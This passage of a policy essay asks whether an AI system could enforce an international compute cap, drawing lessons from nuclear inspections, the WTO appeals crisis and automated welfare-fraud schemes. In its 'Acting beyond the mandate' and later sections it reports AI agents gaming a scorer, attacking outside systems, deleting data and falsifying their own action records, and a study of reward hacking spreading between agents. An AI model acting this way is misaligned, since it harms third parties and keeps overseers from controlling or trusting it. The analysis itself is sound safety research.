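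The cost of inspecting large data centres looks manageable. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that these inspections would cost about the same or less, though building secure chips would cost much more. Protecting secrets during inspections is harder. Under New START, soldiers opened the nose of a missile and laid a soft cover over the warheads so that the other side's inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Engineers haven't finished building an equivalent for AI chips, and Baker names finishing it as one of the two main preparations needed.

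The other is to set up a small inspection system early, with rules that the parties can expand quickly. IAEA powers that needed only a majority vote spread much faster than those that each country's parliament had to ratify. Getting from the rules for research reactors to the Additional Protocol took 36 years. If the parties have only a few years to deal with AI, they would have to put most of the powers that would otherwise come later into the first agreement.

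There is also a physical difference. Uranium leaves particles that a cloth can pick up years later, so a nuclear inspector can afford to arrive a little late. States have always insisted on some warning:

| Arrangement | How soon inspectors could get in |
|---|---|
| Stockholm, 1986 | within 36 hours of a request |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | within 9 hours of naming the site |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | after at least 72 hours' notice |
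| Additional Protocol, 1997 | after 24 hours' notice, or 2 if already on the site |
| Iran deal, 2015 | within 24 days at a disputed site |

An operator could delete the files from a secret training run in minutes, so inspections on this timetable would find the chips but might not reveal what they had been used for. Verification would depend on records inside the chips or on permanent on-site monitors.

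Even false declarations could help inspectors, because a government that has to report where every chip is and what it did can hide a violation only by lying in detail, and detailed lies tend to contradict other evidence. Syria said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed it as being for acid filtration. The IAEA used this discrepancy in concluding that a building Israel had bombed in 2007 was very likely a secret reactor.

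Baker also argues that governments would tolerate disclosing the locations of their data centres, since nearly all of them disclosed their nuclear plants and the superpowers even disclosed their missile bases. That was a reasonable reading in 2023. Since then, Israel and the United States have bombed enrichment plants that Iran had declared, while the one plant that inspectors never saw may have survived. The declarations may have made little difference, since foreign intelligence agencies probably knew where the bombed plants were, but a government deciding whether to open its data centres will remember that Iran's declared plants were bombed. The attack also ended the inspections in Iran, which is particularly awkward for the deterrence plan of Hendrycks and colleagues, in which rivals inspect each other's data centres and also threaten to destroy them.

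Learning from failure may not carry over to AI either. Iraq never finished its bomb, so other states had time to find out what had gone wrong and strengthen the rules. If a secret training run gave its owner a decisive advantage, other states would have no chance to strengthen the treaty afterward.

Most IAEA inspections also apply to countries weaker than those that wrote the rules, whereas a compute cap would need to bind the United States and China. The closest precedents are the treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which each side inspected the other and no neutral body judged either. If a neutral inspector reported a breach to the Security Council in the usual way, the violator could veto the response.

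The Iran deal had a way around a veto. Any party could complain to the Security Council that Iran had broken the agreement, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that vote, but the veto would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September over Russian and Chinese objections. The chip permits that Baker and colleagues later described would work similarly, since a chip would slow down unless somebody kept renewing its permit. A slow chip limits what a violator can do, whereas sanctions only make a violation more expensive. Iran has been under the restored sanctions for more than a year and has not let inspectors into the bombed sites.

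## The rise and paralysis of the WTO's dispute system

The World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted the same device as the Iran deal twenty years earlier. Since 1995, a ruling in a dispute between its members has stood unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Rival powers have rarely accepted a judge they couldn't veto, but they accepted this one and have used it heavily. Although the United States pushed hard for the system in the early 1990s, it blocked the appointment of new appeal judges from 2017, and appeals stopped in December 2019.

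### From a veto to a binding ruling

The WTO's predecessor was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 governments signed in 1947. A government that objected to another's trade barriers could take its complaint to a panel of independent experts. The panel's report had legal force only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it. Losing governments still allowed most reports to be adopted, but by the 1980s they were blocking more of those that affected powerful industries.

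The 1995 rules reversed the default, so a panel report now stands unless all the members reject it or one of the parties appeals. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, whose reports must be "unconditionally accepted by the parties to the dispute" unless every member agrees otherwise, according to the rule quoted in WTTL's *Dispute Settlement Reform Slogs Along*. Governments giving up their veto wanted protection against bad panel rulings, and the right of appeal gave them some. The Appellate Body has seats for seven judges, who serve up to two four-year terms. Three of them hear each case, consider only questions of law, and have at most 90 days to decide.

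The negotiators kept the consensus requirement for appointments, so one government can block the appointment of every adjudicator, even though it can't block a ruling.

### A dispute about bananas

In 1993 the European Community, now the European Union, adopted common rules that favoured bananas from former colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific over Latin American bananas, many of them sold by American companies such as Chiquita. Two GATT panels ruled against European banana rules, in 1993 and 1994, and the European side blocked both reports.

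In February 1996, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and the United States tried again under the new system by asking for consultations, the compulsory first stage. The talks failed, and in May the WTO's members set up a panel, which ruled against Europe a year later. Europe appealed. In September 1997 the Appellate Body upheld most of the ruling, and the members adopted its decision the same month. An arbitrator gave Europe until 1 January 1999 to comply.

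Europe changed its rules, but the United States argued that the new ones had the same faults and asked for permission to retaliate against $520 million of European trade a year. Europe disputed the amount, so the original panellists returned as arbitrators. They compared American trade under the European rules with what that trade would have been under lawful rules, and put the loss at $191.4 million a year. In April 1999 the members authorised retaliation up to that amount.

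The WTO collects no fines and imposes no tariffs, so American customs officers carried out the penalty by charging duties of 100 per cent on a list of European goods that included handbags, bath products and bed linen. The makers of these goods had no part in the banana trade, but they could complain to their own governments. In April 2001 Europe agreed to a plan for new rules, and the United States dropped the duties that July. The last disputes with Latin American countries over bananas formally ended only in 2012.

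The penalty matched the victim's loss and began only when it was authorised, so Europe faced no penalty for more than four years of breaking WTO rules. A government that knows it will lose can still profit from a violation until retaliation is authorised. The winner also needs an economy strong enough to retaliate. Ecuador, the world's largest banana exporter, won permission to retaliate against $201.6 million of trade a year but never used it, because tariffs on European goods would have hurt its own economy more than Europe's.

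### How much states used it

Governments had brought 488 disputes to the WTO by the end of 2014, according to a WTO brochure on the system's first 20 years. They settled about half of them in talks, and a panel usually took about 14 months. By October 2016, panels had issued 202 reports and the Appellate Body 127. The International Court of Justice, which hears other kinds of legal disputes between states, issued roughly 65 judgments in the same period. Brazil's 2026 complaint against the United States is number 646.

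The great powers often brought WTO disputes against each other. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) counted 327 disputes against four of them between 1995 and September 2025: 165 against the United States, 98 against the European Union, 53 against China and 11 against Russia. Nearly half the complaints against China came from the United States. Comerma describes this litigation as partly enforcement of the law and partly bargaining leverage, but the parties still had to argue from an agreed text.

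Losers mostly complied. Roberto Azevêdo, who led the WTO from 2013 to 2020, used to put the compliance rate at around 90 per cent. But the exceptions can last for decades. The agenda for October 2026 listed eight rulings that members had long failed to carry out, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026). In 2000 the United States lost a case about a law that lets many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. It has sent the WTO regular progress reports ever since, and *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), responds to the 247th addendum. By then the EU had reached its own 210th addendum in a case about genetically modified crops, which it lost in 2006.

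A WTO member can still get authorization to retaliate when nobody appeals the panel's ruling. *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* reports that in December 2025 members allowed the EU to retaliate over American duties on Spanish olives, four years after a panel had ruled against the duties.

### What the United States objected to

The United States complains that the Appellate Body made law instead of applying it. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a review by Japan's trade ministry (METI), lists five objections that the United States raised in 2018: that judges missed the 90-day deadline, kept hearing cases after their terms ended, gave opinions on questions they didn't need to settle, second-guessed panels on the meaning of national laws, and treated their own past reports as precedents. The United States added more objections in a 174-page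 report in 2020.

Zeroing, a method of calculating anti-dumping duties, shows why this mattered. Countries may charge extra duty on goods that a foreign company sells abroad for less than at home. Suppose a company charges $100 at home and makes three sales to America, at $80, $100 and $120. On average it isn't dumping. Under zeroing, American officials would have counted the first sale as $20 of dumping but the third as zero instead of minus $20. The total would have been $20 on sales of $300, giving a duty of 6.7 per cent.

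The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. The United States replied that negotiators had argued over the practice in the early 1990s and left it out of the text, and that one clause of the anti-dumping agreement requires judges to accept a government's reading if it is one of several the text permits. When a panel sided with the United States in a case brought by Mexico, the Appellate Body reversed the panel in 2008 and added that panels should follow its earlier decisions unless they had "cogent reasons" not to.

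A 2011 ruling did more political damage. WTO rules on subsidies cover money from governments and "public bodies". American officials treated a company as a public body if the government owned most of it. The Appellate Body required evidence that the company exercised governmental authority, which made it harder to act against cheap loans and steel from Chinese state-owned firms.

The members had almost no way to correct such a reading. They can adopt their own binding interpretation with a three-quarters majority, now 125 of 166 members, but they have never done so. Amending the agreements is harder still. The United States had given up its veto over rulings without gaining a workable way to overrule the judges.

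### What the critics answer

Each complaint has a reply. Following precedent makes the law predictable, and research cited by Comerma found that earlier rulings significantly increase the chance of early settlement in later disputes. The Appellate Body began missing its deadline years before the crisis, but the United States made the delays worse by leaving seats empty. In *Busier than ever*, Pauwelyn and Zhang (2018) found eight cases pending on appeal and 18 before panels in April 2018. The total was at a peak even though new complaints had fallen from 50 in 1997 to 17 in 2017. Only four of the Appellate Body's seven seats were filled at the time.

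In 2019, David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a compromise that addressed the American objections one by one. For example, it restated the 90-day limit and denied that past reports were binding precedents. A great majority of members backed it, but the United States refused because nobody had discussed why the Appellate Body had broken the existing rules or how to make sure it would follow them in future.

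That objection is stronger than it looks, because the 90-day limit was already in the text and restating it wouldn't make judges obey it. But the United States did not say what would. The reform paper it circulated in July 2023 contained no proposals, according to Trade β Blog's *Timeline* (2026).

Scholars disagree about whether the crisis came mainly from judges who overreached, from failures in how the WTO governs itself, or from the collapse of the political bargain behind it. The last explanation fits the events of 2019 better than the first, because the United States refused an offer that proposed limits on the judges. The United States had accepted binding rulings in 1995, six years before China joined the WTO. Overreach was probably the source of the American grievance, and the rivalry with China made the United States less willing to tolerate it.

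### How one member emptied the court

In 2016, the Obama administration opposed a second term for a South Korean judge on the WTO's Appellate Body, arguing that some of the judge's rulings went too far. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment from 2017. As terms ended, the number of judges fell, and only one remained after 10 December 2019. Each appeal requires three judges, so the Appellate Body could no longer function. The last judge left in 2020. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

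On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, presented a proposal to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies, which had now been put forward for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, citing the 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019 that it had listed the month before. It also rejected the view that the Appellate Body should operate fully while members were still discussing reform. Colombia answered that the rules oblige members to fill the seats and that the reform discussions did not excuse leaving them empty.

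A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body with no judges. WTO members can't adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so the loser can block the report indefinitely, as it could under GATT. Diplomats call this an appeal into the void. METI counted 26 of them by the end of March 2025, two of which the parties later resolved by agreement, and at least one more followed in February 2026. METI also counted seven older appeals that stalled when the body ran out of judges.

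On 30 January 2026 a WTO panel ruled in China's favour on American tax credits that pay a bonus to clean-energy projects using American-made materials. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States appealed at the same February meeting at which it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) points to a contradiction, because the United States is among the members that most loudly demand new rules on other countries' subsidies, yet it escaped a ruling on its own.

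Governments also file fewer cases than they did. METI compared the five years before the paralysis with the five years after it:

| | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints filed | 105 | 38 |
| Disputes that went to a panel | 77 | 27 |
| Disputes with an adopted panel report | 44 | 13 |
| Disputes settled, withdrawn or lapsed | 11 | 20 |

The system now works only for disputes that both sides want resolved. Some losers still accept a panel's report when they could block it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions, and settlements have risen. New complaints rose from 10 in 2024 to 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

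### Arbitration among the willing

In April 2020 the EU and other WTO members set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals. Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), members promise to take appeals in their disputes with one another to arbitrators. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each case and aim to finish within 90 days. A dispute that began under the ordinary rules can still end with a binding award.

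In March 2026, ministers from 34 delegations signed a statement of support, the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026). The signatories include China, Japan, Brazil, Britain and the EU. They represent 61 WTO members if the EU's member states are counted separately, and EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026) puts their share of world trade at 60 per cent. The United States and India did not sign.

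Members have rarely needed to arbitrate an appeal. By March 2025 the parties to 13 disputes had agreed to use the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) or procedures modelled on it. Five of these disputes ended in a settlement or something similar, four ended with an adopted panel report, two were still before panels, and two had led to an arbitration award. One award, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. Colombia told the WTO in late 2025 that it had removed the remaining faults, though the EU noted that the matter was still under surveillance. In another award, in July 2025, arbitrators ruled largely for the EU over Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad.

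The small number of MPIA awards is partly a good sign, because governments that can't escape a ruling have more reason to settle. *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023) describes some innovations in the first award that a restored Appellate Body could copy. But the arrangement binds only governments that join it, and the United States, which has faced the most WTO complaints, has not joined.

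### Reform talks in 2026

In 2022 all WTO members, including the United States, promised a fully working system by 2024. Marco Molina, a deputy ambassador from Guatemala, led the drafting of a text of more than 40 pages, but its section on appeals contained only the words "Work in progress". Guatemala reportedly dismissed Molina a week after the draft came out. Another 170 hours of talks in 2024 produced provisional texts on narrower points, such as limiting appeals to 90 days. Members still disagreed about whether the appeal body should be permanent and whether the losing side should have an automatic right to appeal.

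The deadline passed, and a ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no agreement. Members have held information sessions since the autumn. According to the WTO's November report, the second session covered alternatives to litigation and the idea of making panel reports final, which would mean giving up appeals. A third, on 24 November, covered access for poorer countries. The WTO (2026) reported in October that, in separate talks on the rest of WTO reform, members wanted a clearer roadmap to their next ministerial conference.

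That conference is due in 2028. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) describes the members as keeping the discussion alive, "or treading water", until political conditions allow progress. At the October meeting, the United States objected even to the chair summarising what members had said in informal talks.

### What carries over to a machine enforcer

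A machine enforcer has no judges with four-year terms, so nobody could paralyse it by refusing to replace them. But it would still need replacement chips, security fixes, and retraining as developers invented new ways of building powerful models. If each update needed the approval of both Washington and Beijing, either could refuse and let the enforcer fall behind. Neyman's rule that the major powers can amend the watchman only by agreement has this weakness.

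The parties could reverse the default, so that an update takes effect unless both governments object. But then whoever writes the updates could change the enforcer's behaviour and the other side couldn't stop it. They could instead keep the old version in service until they agree on a new one. A similar rule for judges would have saved the Appellate Body, which had none. But the parties would then have to keep an enforcer indefinitely even if one side had come to distrust it, and the United States objected even when Appellate Body judges stayed on only to finish their cases.

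Suppose the enforcer decides that the two merged training runs in the earlier example count as one. American companies rely on merging, and the US government believes the treaty never forbade it. China benefits from the ruling and declines to amend the treaty. The United States would be in the same position as it was with zeroing, except that it would face closed data centres instead of limited extra tariffs. The 56 examples on the US government's WTO list accumulated over twenty years, at fewer than three a year. An enforcer that judged 50 disputes a year and gave one government a grievance in a tenth of them would reach that number in about 11 years, even if most of its rulings were correct.

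Verifying an AI enforcer's alignment may not settle many disputes over the treaty. It would show that the enforcer reads the treaty as its designers intended, but the two governments may have signed the same words with different intentions. The Appellate Body's judges were, as far as anyone knows, trying to interpret a text honestly, and the revolt against them did not depend on anyone suspecting a hidden loyalty.

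The treaty could let a panel of people overrule the enforcer's interpretation for future cases, for example by a vote of five of its seven members. Such a vote would be much easier to reach than the three-quarters of all members that the WTO requires, and a panel that included third countries could act without the consent of either great power. Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on who sits on the panel, so either could block appointments. Letting outside countries fill any seat left vacant for six months would make a blockade harder, if both powers trusted those countries.

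Another option is for the enforcer's mandate to expire every few years unless both governments renew it. This would give each government a regular, lawful way to end enforcement. But the date would be known in advance, so a government that wanted to cheat could prepare for it.

The United States could also disable the Appellate Body without leaving the WTO or fighting anyone. With a machine enforcer, states may lose the chance to revolt. In the earlier example of states with strengths of 100 and 60, the stronger state lost it at 20 per cent conversion. A government that remembered the WTO would want its means of correction working before that point, and without them it might stop converting at 19 per cent.

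## What goes wrong when enforcement is handed over too early

A handover comes too early if people can't yet check the enforcer's judgement or take its power back. No AI system has held such power over a state, so the evidence comes from weaker systems that made mistakes with smaller powers.

### Wrong judgments at scale

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. Software took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period, and compared the result with what the person had declared. The scheme treated anyone who failed to explain a difference as owing a debt. If a worker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half, the software could assume earnings of $1,000 in every fortnight. It could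 then demand back some of the benefits paid in fortnights when the worker had truthfully reported earning nothing. Almost no recipients with earnings had completely stable earnings, according to ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, which describes research by the social security expert Peter Whiteford.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). A more intelligent machine would not have helped, because the government carried on even though tribunals kept rejecting its averaging method and it had legal advice that the method was unlawful.

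Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the official inquiry. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 suspicious files a year by hand. The new scheme called for about 867,000 reviews covering three years of files, roughly 14 times as many per year, and its savings depended on doing them without staff. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of the people contacted got in touch, so officials could have expected averaging to decide most cases. They launched the full system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots.

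Michigan's unemployment agency used its MiDAS system to accuse people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency later reviewed 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85 per cent of the findings the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of those an investigator had also handled, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives a higher figure, 93 per cent, from an earlier review of only some cases.

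Averaging was a problem here too. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) traced 72 per cent of reversals to spreading wages over a whole quarter. In most reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. A treaty enforcer would likewise have to distinguish sloppy accounting from a secret training run.

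In the Netherlands, software scored parents who claimed childcare benefits by their risk of fraud, and officials then demanded that many repay everything over small errors. The courts upheld this harsh reading of the law until 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By the end of 2025 the state had paid more than €1.7 billion in compensation, an average of about €40,400 per victim, according to answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), which implies about 42,000 victims. In July 2026 the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) described the compensation operation as still moving towards completion, while the press asked whether some parents had received too much.

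| Scheme | People affected | How often it was wrong | First wrong decisions to redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | about 433,000 | every debt based only on averaging was unlawful | 2015 to 2028, as planned |
| MiDAS | 49,910 accused | 85% by computer alone, 44% with an investigator | 2013 to 2024 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | about 42,000 compensated, of more than 69,000 who applied | no overall official rate | mid-2000s to after 2026 |

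Compensation was also patchy. Michigan's $20 million settlement covered only about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

Officials could ignore most of these people for years. The United States or China would object to the first wrongly closed data centre, so a bad rule in a treaty would come to light much sooner. But courts, parliaments and a federal labour department could force these agencies to change, and nobody would have that power over an enforcer strong enough to restrain great powers.

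### A false alarm with minutes to decide

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He knew that the satellite system was new and thought that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles. Ground radar showed nothing. Petrov reported a malfunction, though he recalled that the odds had seemed about even. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

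The Soviet leaders might also have doubted the warning, so we can't be sure that Petrov alone prevented a war. But a machine programmed to retaliate whenever the system reported a launch would have done so. Petrov used knowledge that wasn't built into the warning system, and he had the authority to disregard its reports.

A modern AI model could reason as Petrov did, perhaps with more knowledge. The concern is how it would act with little time and no second source of evidence. In this respect, a compute cap is easier to enforce than a ban on nuclear attack, because a forbidden training run takes weeks or months. An enforcer could cut the power and let people look at the evidence before anyone did lasting damage. There would be much less time if somebody were copying a finished model to a hidden site, and designers would be tempted to write the rules for that case.

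### Acting beyond the mandate

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents a difficult hacking test, in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised joint projects to make the automatic scorer accept cheating. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

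Many of the agents that started this had received impossible tasks by mistake. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had not built that check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their task. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others.

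*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable, so some of the detail may be wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

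The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they treated everything in the way as an obstacle. An enforcer whose powers grew with the number of breaches it stopped would have a similar reason to interfere with that count.

Anthropic published a review in September 2026 of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It then downloaded user data and deleted records. An AI enforcer that made a similar assumption could disable the wrong data centre.

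Petrov was right to doubt the evidence on the screen, but Mythos 5 was wrong to keep concluding that its surroundings were simulated. It published malicious software and used login details from one of the 15 systems that installed the software to get into a security company's database. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that it was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the proof was unambiguous. Another model, which Anthropic uses internally, stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but in most replays it kept attacking.

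In July, Anthropic had explained the misbehaviour by saying that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September because the explanation relied on what the models said they believed. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. None of the four models pursued a goal of its own, worked with other agents or hid what it had done. Each was trying too hard to finish the job. Governments might welcome that fault in an enforcer until it acted against them.

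### Mistakes that every copy shares

A majority vote among copies of an enforcer can't correct a mistake they all share, and a mistake that starts in one copy may spread to the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to test how cheating passes between them. Each agent was given a programming problem with a faulty test that honest code could not pass, and was told not to cheat. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work, which showed what the system had accepted.

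Only 4 per cent of agents cheated when the record contained nothing but honest work, but 94 per cent of those who saw an accepted cheat in it did. Suppose three copies of an enforcer vote on whether a data centre broke the cap, and each errs independently. If each is wrong 4 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 200 cases. If each is wrong 94 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in 99 per cent of cases, which is worse than relying on a single copy. Copies of an enforcer would probably consult past rulings in order to be consistent, so one bad ruling could lead them to make more, as the accepted cheat led agents to cheat.

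Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. Resetting the agents worked better. On a new problem, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only written notes and 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record.

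Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates may not apply to legal judgments. The models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This supports building an enforcer from several different models and having some judge without seeing the others' decisions.

Honest agents could also limit the spread if they spoke up early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. With one warning from an honest agent, the number fell to 12, and with two warnings it fell to 2. In another experiment, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

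### A mandate that nobody can end

People eventually switched off all these systems or changed their rules. *AGI and Lock-in* explains why they might be unable to do this with an enforcer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the future "locked in" if it was uncertain before some event and much less uncertain afterwards. Designers could store an enforcer's mandate digitally with error correction to keep the text unchanged for millions of years. They could keep copies in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action would destroy them all. If the enforcer had no military or economic rival, it could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building one.

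Error correction would preserve the mandate exactly, including its mistakes. Suppose the parties permanently cap compute because nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe, and researchers learn how ten years later. The enforcer might keep closing data centres that could be finding cures for diseases. A mandate to keep the peace could be worse. If it defined peace as the survival of the governments that signed it, the enforcer might protect a dictatorship from its own people for as long as the enforcer ran.

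Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also suggest that if a new situation made a cautious institution's goals ambiguous, it could block the ideas or inventions that caused the ambiguity, and in the extreme case halt technological progress. They claim that such permanence is feasible but leave open how likely it is. Perhaps few people would create an institution that they couldn't later change. Permanence can also protect something good, such as a democracy or a ban on biological weapons. But a bad mandate could do far more harm over a million years than over two, so locking one in is the most serious failure that could follow an early handover.

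### Why governments would hurry

Robodebt's designers removed people from the process to save money. Rival governments would have a stronger motive to do the same, because each might fear that the other would hand over enforcement first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government loses 100 if it gives power to a misaligned enforcer, and 40 if its rival's enforcer takes control first. If it hands over today, there is a 10 per cent chance of misalignment, so its expected loss is 10. Another year of testing would lower that chance to 4 per cent, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival would act during the year. The expected loss from waiting is then

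0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 4 = 11.2.

The government hands over now, although its expected loss would be only 4 if it knew that the rival was waiting too. It would prefer to wait if it thought the chance of the rival acting first was below about one in six. Inspections could therefore change the decision by convincing each side that the other wasn't about to act, even if they revealed nothing new about alignment.

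Speed creates a similar pressure after the handover. If one side's system must wait for a general's approval and the other's acts at once, the approval requirement starts to look like a weakness. A single order can remove it, but restoring it is harder because the state must accept a disadvantage that its rival can see.

### Which safeguards survive a stronger enforcer

A human veto needs a person who hears about the action in time and has information that didn't come from the enforcer. OpenAI's staff couldn't have vetoed an attack that they didn't know about. In Michigan, the agency reversed 44 per cent of the computer's accusations that investigators had reviewed, compared with 85 per cent of those they hadn't, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. A reviewer can also believe a false account. Anthropic tested a monitor that read the models' written reasoning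 after the event, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the false explanation in that reasoning, that the environment was simulated.

The parties would also have to decide who held the veto. If each government could block any action, a cheat would block its own punishment. If only the accuser could block an action, the accused would have no protection. A neutral panel seems better, as long as the enforcer can't act without the panel's approval. But once an enforcer is stronger than its supervisors, a veto written into its instructions works only if the enforcer obeys it, and nobody has verified that it will.

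An expiry date has the same weakness if it is only a date in a treaty. The renewable chip permits described earlier would work better, because the enforcer's power would end unless the parties renewed them. This could restrain an enforcer somewhat stronger than its owners, since they could refuse to sign without having to fight it. But the enforcer could get around the permits if it could steal or forge the signing keys, or if it controlled factories and could make chips that needed no permit.

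Governments that share an AI enforcer must decide how many of them have to agree before it can be switched off. Suppose the enforcer goes wrong, and each of two governments has an independent 70 per cent chance of noticing in time. If either can switch it off alone, the chance of stopping it is 91 per cent. If both have to agree, it is 49 per cent. But letting either act alone also lets a government that is cheating switch the enforcer off, while requiring both to agree leaves a wronged government unprotected if its rival refuses. The problem would ease if there were five holders of the off-switch, including some outside countries, and any three could stop the enforcer, provided the great powers trusted those countries.

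An enforcer has to survive attacks by a government that it is punishing, so its designers would give it spare copies, protected power supplies and many sites. The same features would make it hard to switch off. The off-switch would also be useless if a violator could easily disable it or use it without permission.

A veto, an expiry date or an off-switch is dependable only while people could defeat the enforcer anyway. A handover is reversible if people can undo it without the enforcer's cooperation, which requires keeping enough strength outside the enforcer. The earlier example of two states with strengths of 100 and 60 left some room for this, but hardly any if an attacker had the advantage of surprise.

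The parties would also have to keep their inspectors and analysts in practice, at some expense, so that they could take over from the AI. Michigan ended automatic fraud rulings in August 2015 and had trained staff decide instead, which it could do only because it still had such staff. The enforcer's punishments should also be reversible, because if the evidence is wrong, pausing a data centre for a week does much less harm than destroying it.

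The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a clear way to challenge automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms so that experts could examine them, and a body to audit such systems. Publishing an AI enforcer's rules would also help cheats, as publishing an AI inspector's rules would, so an independent body that could read everything without publishing it might be the better compromise.

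### Whether people do any better

The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that automation could make decisions more accurate and consistent, and human enforcers make terrible mistakes. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's decision, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people aboard, because commanders had taken it for a spy plane. In March 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq, claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had been back in the country for nearly four months and had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invaders found no stockpiles, and more than 100,000 civilians died in the violence that followed.

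Everyday human judgment is also unreliable. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had stopped letting its computer decide cases alone, judges still reversed or changed 41 per cent of all the agency's decisions that reached them on appeal. People usually appeal the most doubtful-looking decisions, so the agency's overall error rate was probably lower, but still high.

An AI enforcer that examined the evidence carefully might have avoided the airliner and the invasion. It would have no career to protect and could not get tired. A mistake in its rules would also be easier to fix than the habits of thousands of officials, since one correction would reach every copy. These are strong reasons to let AI systems judge evidence and eventually impose small penalties.

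This argument is weaker when nobody can take the power back. Human enforcers, like the general in the earlier comparison, need other people's support, and the United States did withdraw its troops from Iraq in 2011, although many people had already died by then.

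## Plans that keep enforcement in human hands until alignment is solved

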